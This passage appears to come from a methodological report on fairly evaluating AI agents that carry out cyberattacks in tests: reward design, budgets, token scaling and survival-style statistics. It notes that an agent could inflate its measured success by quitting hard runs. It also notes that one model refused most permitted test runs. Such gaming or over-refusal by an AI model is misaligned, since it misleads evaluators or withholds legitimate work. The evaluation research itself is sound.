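| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 |

The last two rows show that neither simple nor detailed rewards are best in general. A penalty for losing the whole network gives a defender little information about how to prevent the first losses, and it disappears as the defender improves.

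In a more realistic simulator with 13 machines, the advantage was much smaller. Agents averaged 1.29 compromised machines with the simple positive reward and 1.41 with the simulator's standard reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple reward did worse, at 3.11 against 2.02. Attackers also disrupted the important server more often with the simple reward, about 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. The standard reward heavily penalizes that disruption, whereas the score counts all machines equally. An independent score allows a comparison across rewards, but it still reflects a choice about which outcomes matter.

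These results do not show that attackers should have sparse rewards. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that a defender begins with a clean network and can earn the positive reward immediately. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends sparse rewards for defenders for the same reason. An attacker starts far from its goal and may never find a sparse reward by chance. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) reports that reward shaping made learning faster and less variable in a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, but could also change the policy.

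In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to raise its privileges on Linux machines. They started from a partly trained model, which succeeded in 76% of its test runs, and trained it further with each of four rewards. All four gave 1 point for success and took away 1 for failure. The first added nothing else, the second added up to 1 point for finishing in few rounds, the third added up to 0.1 points for using little computing time, and the fourth added both bonuses. A round is one call to the model and any actions that follow. A success always earned more than a failure, so no agent could profit from avoiding the goal.

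At their best, the four versions were almost equal, with success rates of 87% to 90% on test scenarios within 20 rounds. They then got worse as training continued:

| Reward | Success at best checkpoint | Success at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and low computing time | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome, few rounds and low computing time | 87% | 79% |

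The round bonus lowered the final success rate by 8 percentage points whether or not the agent also had the time bonus. Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus encouraged agents to try familiar attacks before checking whether the machine was vulnerable to them. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so either drop alone could be chance, but the same drop in both comparisons makes the explanation more plausible. A guided agent with this bonus could easily have had a lower success rate than an unguided agent without it, even if the guidance was useful.

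### Equal rewards with unequal information

The reward-only agents of Li and colleagues earned rewards that depended on a stage they could not see. The coffee task shows how this affects learning. Suppose an agent reaches the office with coffee half the time but cannot observe whether it has the coffee. The immediate reward is 1 with coffee and 0 without, so the agent's estimate will settle near 0.5, which is wrong in both cases.

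*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used small hidden state machines to test whether an agent with a memory could work out the stage for itself. At each step, either the agent or chance selects a symbol, which moves the machine to its next state. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in the right state. Allchin also trained a simple classifier to read the state from the agent's neural network, to check whether the agent was tracking it.

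In one task, the agent had to make the number of 1s in a sequence even. When Allchin trained the network directly to report the state, it did so perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. But a basic reinforcement-learning method reached only 66% of the best achievable success rate, about the same as random play, and the network held almost no trace of the state. Five times as much training made no difference. A stronger method reached about 80%. On a similar task that involved counting in threes, more training raised the basic method's result from 51% to 95%.

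In a task with five hidden states, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the state on 10% of steps and was random otherwise. This raised the classifier's advantage over always guessing the most common state from 14 percentage points to 38. Reward shaping based on the hidden state also helped the agents learn that state, because the extra reward carried information about it. Two agents with the same final goal can therefore receive different amounts of information through their rewards.

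Attack stages are probably easier to infer than the states in Allchin's hardest tasks. In those tasks, no symbol ever led from two different states to the same one, so an agent that lost track of its state could not recover. In an attack, once the agent finds a new password, its next task is to connect, whether it was searching for passwords or already had one to try. However, the reward-only agents of Li and colleagues lacked the recurrent memory that Allchin's agents had. They chose their actions from the latest observation, so they could use only the clues it contained.

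### The stage-aware baseline and imagined experience

The cross-product baseline of Toro Icarte and colleagues is fairer because it observes the current stage. It learns a separate value *Q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) for each action at each stage *u*, instead of one value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for all stages. In the coffee task, the agent then has two estimates for reaching the office instead of an average of the two cases. The reward no longer depends on history hidden from the agent, so ordinary learning methods keep their usual guarantees.

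The guided agents also learned from counterfactual experiences, the "what if" experiences described earlier. A machine with six unfinished stages produces six experiences from each action, one real and five imagined.

In the office tasks, agents with counterfactual experiences clearly outperformed the stage-aware baseline over 60 trials, although the gap was smaller when the agents learned only the hardest task. The gap was much larger in a Minecraft-like world, where rewards were harder to find. In another test, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points. Agents with counterfactual experiences completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

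A different robot task is closer to a network attack that must pass through a series of machines. The robot had to reach five points in a row, and only the last one brought a reward. Counterfactual experiences helped a little, but the results were unreliable. Imagining other stages is useful only if the agent sometimes does something that would have counted at one of them. A robot that never gets near the last point has no such experience to reuse, and neither would an attacker that never gets near the last machine. A method that learned a separate skill for each move between stages did better on this task because it got a reward for each move.

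Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested potential-based shaping. It helped both the baseline and the agents with counterfactual experiences in the grid worlds, but not in the tasks with continuous movement. In the environment with moving balls, it made every method worse when the agents had to learn several tasks. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but this does not ensure that a neural network will find that policy sooner.

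None of these tests measured the benefit of knowing the stage, because all the agents knew it. In the experiments with neural networks, the comparison with the baseline also mixed the effect of counterfactual experiences with the effect of more practice per step. With the moving balls, for example, the baseline learned from 32 stored experiences at each step, while an agent with counterfactual experiences learned from 32 for every stage of the machine, or 192 with six stages. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice. A baseline that learned from 192 real experiences per step would have helped to separate the two effects.

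### A ladder of baselines

An evaluator can find out what each part of the guidance contributes by adding one part at a time. Each agent in the table keeps everything from the row above unless otherwise noted.

| Agent | What changes | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Earns only the environment's own reward | Starting point |
| Stage rewards | Earns the reward machine's rewards instead | Effect of rewards along the way |
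| Stage visible | Observes the current stage | Effect of knowing the stage |
| Extra practice | Learns from more stored experiences per step | Effect of additional updates |
| Imagined practice | Uses counterfactual experiences for some of those updates | Effect of knowing the machine's rules |
| Larger network | Has as many weights as all the separate networks together | Effect of capacity |
| Separate networks | Divides those weights into one network per stage | Effect of splitting the policy |

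The evaluator should score all seven agents by the same outcome, such as the share of attempts that reach the goal. The evaluator cannot use total reward for the first comparison because the plain agent earns its reward under different rules.

The 2024 experiment compared an agent with stage rewards to one with separate networks, so it skipped the steps in between. Potteiger and colleagues covered the first three rows, and nearly all of their gain in final success came from the second. Toro Icarte and colleagues went from a visible stage to imagined practice without testing extra practice alone. Adding these results together would be risky because the environments and learning methods differed.

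The order in which an evaluator adds parts to the agent can also affect the result. Knowing the stage might be of little use to a small network that cannot learn a different behaviour for each stage, but very useful to a larger one. An evaluator who adds the stage before enlarging the network would then attribute most of the improvement to the larger network. To check for this, the evaluator can start from the complete guided agent and remove a single part at a time. If the stage matters a great deal when added and hardly at all when removed, or the reverse, its effect depends on the other parts, and no single figure describes it.

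If researchers claim that a particular way of learning from the stages is better, the baseline agent should be able to see the stages too. That baseline already relies on expert knowledge, since experts had to define the stages and write the program that detects them. To measure how much an attacker would gain from all the expert knowledge, researchers should use the plain agent as the baseline instead.

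### Language-model agents without training

A language-model agent with fixed weights does not learn from a reward during the test. The evaluator instead has to give both agents the same goal, the same way of judging success, and the same kind of feedback after each action.

Both agents should have the same goal, worded the same way. Normann and colleagues tested an untrained model on the same 12 scenarios with three prompts, with 240 runs per prompt. The model succeeded in 42.1% of runs with a detailed prompt, 25.4% with one focused on the budget, and 21.7% with a minimal one. Their fully trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. If an evaluator gave the untrained model the detailed prompt when guided and the minimal one when unguided, the guided agent could succeed almost twice as often even if its planner did nothing. Placebo guidance, which has the same form and length as real guidance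 but no useful content, can help rule out some of these effects.

The success check should not depend on either agent's account of what it did. In the same study, each machine had a file that only its administrator could read, containing a new random secret for every run. The harness counted a run as successful only after checking that secret. A guided agent whose planner marks the last task as "done" should have to pass the same test as an agent without a planner.

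Equal feedback is harder to arrange, because guidance often creates extra feedback. To move from one stage to the next, a state machine has to detect that a login worked or that privileges have risen. If the harness passes this on, the guided agent learns that its last action succeeded, while the unguided agent has to work that out from the raw output. The evaluator can instead give both agents the confirmation and only the guided agent the list of stages, so that the difference between them reflects the list. The same applies to error messages and to reminders when the model replies without taking an action. Normann and colleagues kept these rules the same in training and testing so that differences in behaviour would come from the model and not from the harness.

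Guidance that contains part of the answer changes the task. In another part of their study, Normann and colleagues trained the small model on a larger model's solutions to practice scenarios. When the larger model saw hidden information about the solution, it succeeded more often and in fewer steps, but the small model did not necessarily learn more from these examples. When the examples included the larger model's full reasoning, the small model solved 65.2% of new scenarios after learning from the guided solutions and 73.2% after learning from the unguided ones. The researchers think the unguided examples were more useful because they showed how to explore and recover from mistakes, which an agent that already knows the route has less need to do.

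## What does a fixed budget hold equal?

Two agents with the same reward and information may still get different amounts of practice or computation. Evaluators try to prevent this by giving both agents the same budget. They can set it in episodes, steps, weight updates, tokens, money or time, but whichever unit the evaluators fix, the agents can still use different amounts of the others.

### Equal episodes, unequal practice

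Li and colleagues gave every agent 100 training episodes, but agents that finished their episodes in fewer steps got less practice. On the chain network, the reward-only baseline took about twice as many training steps as the guided agent with the same machine. The totals were about 37,500 and 18,600 with the four-stage machine, and about 21,800 and 10,400 with the five-stage machine.

The baseline also had about twice as many chances to learn from that experience. At 100 stored experiences per step, the four-stage guided agent made about 1.9 million draws from its memory, and its baseline made 3.7 million. If the program followed the printed algorithm, the guided agent also divided its draws among three neural networks, so each received about 620,000 on average, a sixth of what the baseline's single network received.

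This inequality is itself the finding that the guided agents needed half as many steps in training, so it doesn't undermine that result, but it does matter when comparing the trained policies. More practice usually helps, so the comparison probably favoured the reward-only agents, yet the guided agents still needed fewer steps in evaluation. Their advantage might have been larger after equal practice, but more training can also make a policy worse, as it did for the small language model that Normann and colleagues trained.

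With a budget of 18,600 steps each, the guided agent would have completed its 100 episodes and the baseline perhaps 50 or fewer, since early episodes tend to be the longest. That experiment would show which agent learns more from the same amount of interaction with the network, whereas the actual experiment showed which agent was better after the same number of attempts. Both comparisons are reasonable, but their results could differ, and a claim that guidance makes learning more efficient requires the equal-step comparison.

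### Choosing a unit

| Unit | When it is useful | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Each attempt is costly, for example because someone has to reset the network | Length of each attempt |
| Steps | Each action is slow or could set off an alarm | Computing behind each action |
| Weight updates | The evaluator is comparing learning methods | Amount of new experience |
| Tokens | Both agents use the same language model | Price, time and work done by tools |
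| Money | The agents use different models, or the question is what an attacker can afford | Number of steps and tokens |
| Wall-clock time | The attacker has to finish before a defender reacts | Hardware and money |

The choice of unit can change which agent looks more efficient. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested language models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per run. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of the challenges and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76%. DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls (such as requests to execute a command) per run, while Opus averaged 24, but the complete set of runs cost $49 with DeepSeek and $95 with Opus. DeepSeek was therefore more efficient by cost but less efficient by tool calls. Most of the models gained little after about 50 calls, whereas DeepSeek was still solving challenges after 800,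 so a limit of 50 calls would have lowered its score far more than theirs.

Equal numbers of tokens can also cost very different amounts. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The difference should be much smaller when a guided and an unguided agent use the same model, but it may not disappear. Providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so an agent that often rereads a long plan may use many more tokens at little extra cost.

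Because prices change, an evaluator who repeats a test a year later with the same dollar limit may give the agent much more computing. Wall-clock time depends on how busy the provider is, which has nothing to do with guidance.

Budgets can be converted from one unit to another only roughly. To compare tests that had limits in turns, hours or tokens, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked how many tokens their own agents had used by the time each limit would have stopped them. On one software test, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, and on another, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million. An agent that writes more per turn would give a different conversion. Recording every unit during the test is safer, because anyone can then compare the agents by steps, tokens or cost.

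### Hidden budgets

Guidance often uses resources that the official budget does not count. Suppose two agents may take 100 steps each, and the guided one consults a separate planning model before every step. Over 100 steps, the guided agent makes 200 model calls and the baseline makes 100. In one test of a planner, the agent took fewer steps but more time. The fairest solution is to count all tokens, whichever model uses them. The evaluator can also give the baseline a second call per step to review its progress without being given a plan.

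McFadyen and colleagues counted all the tokens the tested model read and wrote, but not those of a separate model that stopped runs when answers became repetitive. Kassianik and colleagues left out the cost of running commands and programs, of infrastructure, and of human review. These omissions matter little in a comparison if the agents use about the same amount of whatever was left out, but they do matter if one agent does most of its work with long-running programs.

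Tuning is easy to overlook because it happens before the test, and agents with the same settings may not be equally well tuned. Li and colleagues used the same settings for all four agents and describe them as "empirically determined", but don't say which agents they used to determine them. If they chose a learning rate that worked well for the guided agents, it might have been a poor choice for the others.

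Trying more settings can also create an apparent improvement by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts for the guided agent and keeps the best, but uses the first prompt written for the baseline. If all the prompts are equally good and chance shifts each measured success rate by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), the best of the 20 will look about 9 points better than average. Guidance will then appear to help even if it does nothing. Testing the chosen prompt on new tasks removes this lucky gain. But if some prompts really are better than others, the agent with the longer search keeps an advantage unless both agents get the same number of trials on practice tasks.

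The designer's hours are harder to match, because creating guidance includes writing down expert knowledge. An evaluator can at least report those hours and spend as many improving the baseline's prompt. Otherwise, the result may show only that an agent works better when someone spends more time on it.

Computing used before the test can matter as much as computing used during it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far attackers could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing and no outside help in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They used a 2024 language model that anyone could download and 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. With eight hours of processor time, costing less than $36, success rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which would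 put it above 81%.

The gains were largest when attackers could restart as often as they liked. A challenge then counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so part of the improvement came from having more attempts. The result fairly measures what $36 buys an attacker, but not how much better the agent became at each attempt. The model was also weak by current standards, and a stronger one would have less room to improve on such easy challenges.

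Wei and colleagues found that improvements made before an attack took a lot of computing because they required practice tasks and repeated testing. At small budgets, attackers gained more by spending on the attack itself. But an improvement made in advance can be reused, so one that costs $36 adds only 36 cents per target if the attacker uses the agent against 100 targets. A budget that covers only the test attempts would leave out this cost, and an evaluator could mistake the effect of the extra preparation for the effect of guidance.

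### How success grows with tokens

AISI gives models five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each on its narrow cyber tasks, which test individual skills, and 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. The institute knows the smaller limit is low, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it keeps results comparable over time. Without it, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability.

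Agents show much more ability with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the study's illustrative example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, worth roughly 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Each further gain therefore costs more, although the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10.

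According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the narrow tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. For the best current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

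A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If guidance mainly helps an agent keep track of a long attack, a test with 2.5 million tokens per attempt may miss most of the benefit. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 20 million, a guided and an unguided agent could both have failed every time, even if one was much better. Tasks that are too easy can also hide a difference. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, so guidance could not have raised its success rate on them. To detect a difference, the evaluator needs tasks and a budget that let at least one agent succeed sometimes but not always.

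Giving every agent the same limit can also favor some agents over others. Newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones did, so improvement over time looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Guided and unguided agents could likewise differ in how much they gain from additional tokens.

AISI checked for this problem when it compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. At 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute repeated the test with 50 million tokens and 96 tasks instead of 70, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This makes the finding much more convincing than a result at one budget. An evaluator of guidance could likewise repeat at least part of the test with 20 times the budget.

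One way to choose a budget is to minimize the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed and very long ones often continue after the agent has made a fatal mistake. Cost per success can mislead when reported without the success rate. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at 42 cents, but solved only 9% of the challenges. Its cost was low because it refused 106 of 117 runs almost immediately.

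### Curves that cross

Evaluators can plot success against a range of budgets instead of reporting it at only one. They can sometimes do this without extra runs. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 30 million tokens, and one fails. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million, 60% at 12 million and 80% at 30 million. A test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have measured only the 20% rate.

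Researchers can apply a lower spending limit to completed runs if the agents had no information about their budget, since otherwise the agents might have worked differently with less to spend. Kassianik and colleagues' agents met this condition, and the researchers applied a limit of 80 cents. At that limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash led Claude Opus 4.8 by about 20 percentage points (76% to 56%). With the full budget, the lead was 12 points, so neither figure alone describes the difference between the two models.

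For an agent that learns from reward, the evaluator can test the policy at intervals during training and plot the results against the number of steps taken. Some agents gradually explore less over a planned training period, so an agent halfway through one period is not equivalent to an agent at the end of a period half as long. Li and colleagues' agents explored at a constant rate, so they would not have had this problem.

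The slope at the end of a curve shows whether the budget was large enough to find an agent's limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculated it from the success rates at the full budget *B* and at half of it:

slope = [success(B) − success(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a rise in success from 60% to 63% over the last doubling gives a slope of about 10. The researchers treated a slope below 1 as a sign that the curve was levelling off. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens. Comparing agents with and without guidance can be informative before their curves level off, but the evaluator should check whether the gap between the curves is still changing.

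If the two agents' success curves cross, the budget determines which agent ranks higher. Suppose guidance gives an agent a fast start but discourages it from trying routes outside the plan. With 1 million tokens, the guided agent succeeds 30% of the time and the unguided one 20%. Each doubling of the budget adds 4 percentage points for the guided agent and 7 for the unguided one, so the curves cross at about 10 million tokens. An evaluator who used 2.5 million tokens would correctly find that guidance raised success by 6 points at that budget, and one who used 50 million would correctly find that it lowered success by 7.

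Similarly, on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh of the 32 steps with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. With the full 100 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2's early lead was small and could be due to chance, but a test that stopped there would have ranked it first.

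Curves can also cross when an evaluator divides the same total budget in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On a command-line test, the long attempt did better until the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. At 10 million, the ten short attempts solved 72% of the tasks and the long one solved 66%, though for Claude Opus 4.6 the long attempt was still better. The researchers did not run this analysis on cyber tasks, but the same could easily happen there. If a guided agent restarts whenever its plan fails while the baseline continues with a single attempt, their results can differ because of the restarts even when both use the same number of tokens.

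## What do the steps to the goal show?

With a fixed budget, some runs end before the agent reaches the goal. Evaluators often still report the average number of steps per run. That average falls when an agent reaches the goal in fewer steps, succeeds more often, or gives up sooner on the tasks it fails, so a lower average does not necessarily mean a faster agent.

### When the mean and the median disagree

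In the reward-machine experiment, either of the two guided agents can look better on the mesh network, depending on the kind of average:

| Guided agent | Mean, training | Median, training | Mean, evaluation | Median, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage | 302.01 | 225 | 329.34 | 206 |
| Five-stage | 290.85 | 235 | 295.48 | 211 |

In evaluation, the five-stage agent's mean was 34 steps per episode lower than the four-stage agent's, but its median was 5 steps higher. Li and colleagues used the means to conclude that the more detailed machine works better. They used medians to compare the guided agents with the reward-only ones on this network. The guided agent took 206 steps against 336 with the four-stage machine, and 211 against 305 with the five-stage machine. The paper does not report means for the reward-only agents on this network, so readers cannot check whether the means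 also favour guidance.

A few long episodes could explain the discrepancy. Over 50 evaluation episodes, a difference of 34 steps per episode adds up to about 1,700 steps. If two episodes ran to the limit of 1,500 actions instead of finishing in about 200, they would add 2,600 steps to the total but barely change the median. The five-stage agent may therefore have got stuck less often but been no faster in a typical episode. Li and colleagues do not report how many episodes reached the limit.

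A run that reaches the 1,500-step limit without success is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that the agent would have needed more than 1,500 steps. Counting the run as 1,500 steps makes the mean too low, by an amount that depends on the limit. The reward-only agent that averaged 767 steps on the chain network is an extreme case. If its successful episodes took about 25 steps, like those of the other agents, and its failures took 1,500, then it failed about half the time and no episode took close to 767 steps. With a limit of 3,000, the same policy would have averaged about 1,500 steps, assuming the failed episodes still failed.

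Leaving out the censored runs also distorts the comparison, because it can make a less capable agent look faster. Suppose one agent solves an easy challenge in 10 steps and a hard one in 40, while another solves the easy one in 10 and fails the hard one. The first agent averages 25 steps over its successful runs, and the second averages 10.

### Three agent designs on 30 web challenges

Language-model agents raise the same problem, and they can also stop on their own. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested whether adding structure to an agent improves it. They chose 30 capture-the-flag challenges from the XBOW benchmark (10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard), covering 14 kinds of web application weakness. They first solved all 30 by hand so they could later see where the agents went wrong. Each agent received only the web application's address.

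The simplest design is a single Executor, which explores the application, then makes and carries out its own plan. The second design adds an Evaluator, which scores the Executor's stated reason for each action and can send the action back up to three times. It judges each action without seeing the full record of the run. The third design also has a Planner, which explores the application first and writes a plan for both the Executor and the Evaluator. All three designs use the same basic prompt and tools, and the prompt allows the agents to give up on a challenge they judge unsolvable.

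Each design attempted every challenge three times, with a limit of 50 steps and no memory between runs. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, once per challenge as an outside baseline.

| Agent | Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Mean steps | Mean cost | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | Not reported | 36.74 | $1.43 | 162 s |
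| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 31.56 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and Evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 28.76 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 24.09 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 45.52 | $1.26 | 285 s |

GPT-5 is far behind current models. On the easiest challenges in its test on real software and hardware, Irregular measured a rise from 14% to 63% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra alone. The study by Bouchari and colleagues is therefore more useful now as an example of how to interpret step counts than as a measure of what agents can do.

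Per attempt, the last four agents succeeded at different rates: 50%, 56% and 59% for the GPT-5 designs, and 63% for Claude Code. They look equal by the number of challenges solved at least once, but that count favors the three agents that had three attempts at each challenge. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, did at least as well per attempt as the agents the researchers had built for the task, but it used a different model, so the result is weak evidence about its harness.

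More structure made the GPT-5 agents more consistent. The Executor alone solved 12 challenges in all three runs, compared with 14 for the design with an Evaluator and 16 for the full design. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that structure improved reliability but did not widen the range of challenges that the agent could solve at all. The full design had eight more successes than the Executor alone, and some of these could be luck.

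The full design took fewer steps than the Executor alone but almost three times as long, because each step took about 38 seconds instead of 11. The step counts leave out the Evaluator's calls, which are part of that extra work. Based on how often it objected, the Evaluator sent back about 3.8 actions per run without a Planner and 3.3 with one. If the counts also leave out those rejected actions, adding them back gives about 32.6 and 27.4 steps. Adding only an Evaluator then saves no steps over the Executor alone, which took 31.56.

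### Why the average fell

Bouchari and colleagues report that successful runs took about 11 steps on average in all three designs. This figure must be approximate, because if the Executor's successful runs had averaged exactly 11 steps, then to produce the overall mean its failed runs would have had to average 52 steps, which is above the limit.

An average of 13 steps per success fits the other results better. The Executor's failures then average 50 steps, and those of the full design average 40, about where the researchers say that it usually quit. With these numbers, the fall in the overall average has two parts:

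| | Success rate | Steps per success | Steps per failure | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 50% | 13 | 50 | 31.5 |
| Only the success rate changes | 59% | 13 | 50 | 28.2 |
| Full design | 59% | 13 | 40 | 24.1 |

More frequent success accounts for 3.3 of the 7.4 steps saved, and shorter failures account for the other 4.1. This split is rough, and it depends on the order of the calculation. Calculating the effect of shorter failures first gives 5.0 steps for shorter failures and 2.4 for more frequent success. Either way, at least half of the apparent gain in speed comes from failing in fewer steps, and on these assumptions none of it comes from reaching the goal sooner.

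A breakdown by difficulty suggests that the Planner sped up some successful runs. On medium challenges, the average successful run took 22 steps with only the Evaluator and 17 with the Planner added. On hard challenges, the average fell from 25 to 22, while on easy ones it rose from 9 to 10. The "about 11" may therefore be closer to the length of a typical successful run, most likely on an easy challenge, than to the true mean.

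Comparing only successful runs has another weakness, because each agent's successes are a different selection of runs. An agent that solves a few more hard challenges adds long runs to its average and can look slower. Comparing the agents on the same challenges reduces this problem.

The records of individual runs show where the Executor lost time. In one successful run, it confirmed a weakness at step 9, spent the next six steps on unrelated guesses and found the flag at step 22. In one failed run, it had found a way past the application's filter by step 31, but then searched image files for the flag until it reached the limit. A plan could help with both problems, but it would reduce the number of steps to the goal only in the first run. In the second, the agent never reached the goal, so a plan would either turn the failure into a success or end it sooner.

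### Success within a given number of steps

The curve of success against budget, plotted here in steps, can separate these effects:

F(n) = runs that succeeded within n steps / all runs

Failed runs stay in the denominator, so an agent cannot improve its curve by failing quickly. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) recommend this practice in *COCO*, their method for comparing optimisation programs. The curve's height at the limit is the success rate, and a steeper start means that the successful runs finished sooner. For the three GPT-5 designs, the curves would end at 50%, 56% and 59%.

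Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, argue for reporting the whole distribution of running times. The mean may be enough for someone with unlimited time, but someone with a deadline needs to know the chance of success before it. In their example, the mean and standard deviation are both 100 seconds. Someone who knows only these two numbers would have to allow 1,100 seconds to be sure of a 99% chance of success. Someone who also knows that the running times follow an exponential distribution would have to allow only 460 seconds.

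A similar curve can show partial progress. AISI plots the average number of attack stages completed on The Last Ones against the tokens used, along with the best and worst runs. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 stages over ten attempts. Three attempts completed every stage and took over the whole network, which few readers would guess from the average. The other seven must have averaged about 18 stages.

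### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Calculating the curve is simple if every run has the same limit and nothing else interrupts it. But suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a limit of 50 steps. Five succeed, after 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps. Three reach the limit. Server failures unrelated to the agent interrupt the other two after 12 and 15 steps.

Counting the two interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, which is probably too low, since either might have succeeded later. Leaving them out gives 62.5%, but ignores that neither had succeeded in its first 12 steps. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts each run for as long as it lasted.

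It works out the share of runs that have not yet succeeded, *S*. Whenever a run succeeds, the evaluator multiplies *S* by the fraction of the runs still in progress that did not succeed at that step:

S(n) = product of (1 − dᵢ / rᵢ) over all steps up to n with a success

Here *rᵢ* is the number of runs still in progress just before step *i*, and *dᵢ* is the number that succeed at that step.

| Step | Runs in progress | What happens | Share not yet successful |
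|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | One success | 9/10 = 90% |
| 10 | 9 | One success | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 12 and 15 | 8 | Two interruptions | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | One success | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |
| 30 | 5 | One success | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |
| 40 | 4 | One success | 53% × 3/4 = 40% |
| 50 | 3 | Limit reached | 40% |

The estimated chance of success within 50 steps is therefore 60%. The interruptions do not change *S* directly, but they leave fewer runs in progress, so each later success lowers *S* by more. The estimated median is 40 steps, where the share without success first falls below half. The median for the five successful runs alone is 20 steps.

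Evaluators who want a single number can use the restricted mean, which is the average number of steps before success or the limit, whichever comes first. It equals the area under the curve of *S* up to the limit. In this example, *S* is 1 for 5 steps, 0.9 for the next 5, 0.8 for 10, 0.67 for 10, 0.53 for 10 and 0.4 for the last 10:

5 + 4.5 + 8 + 6.7 + 5.3 + 4 = 33.5 steps

The ten runs took an average of 28.2 steps, which underestimates the time to the goal because the interruptions cut two runs short. The restricted mean still depends on the limit, so evaluators should report the limit with it and use the same limit for both agents.

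*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these tools to language-model agents that could claim a reward early or wait, with censoring at 20 steps. The restricted mean in that test is the average number of steps the agents waited. A lower value therefore means more impatience, whereas in a security test it means faster success.

### When an agent gives up

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that interrupted runs had the same prospects as those that continued. That is reasonable when a server failure interrupts a run, but an agent usually gives up because it is making no progress, so its prospects were probably worse.

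Suppose the agent had chosen to quit the two runs that ended after 12 and 15 steps. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would assign each abandoned run a 50% chance of later success, because three of the six runs that continued past step 15 succeeded. An agent could therefore raise its estimated success rate by quitting whenever a challenge looked hard.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robots that move objects between bins, handles a similar problem by separating two kinds of failure. If a robot runs out of time while still working, the attempt is treated as censored. If it drops an object and cannot recover it, the time to success is treated as infinite. The second rule also suits an agent that gives up. Its run stays in the denominator as a failure at every later step, which makes the success rate in the example 50%.

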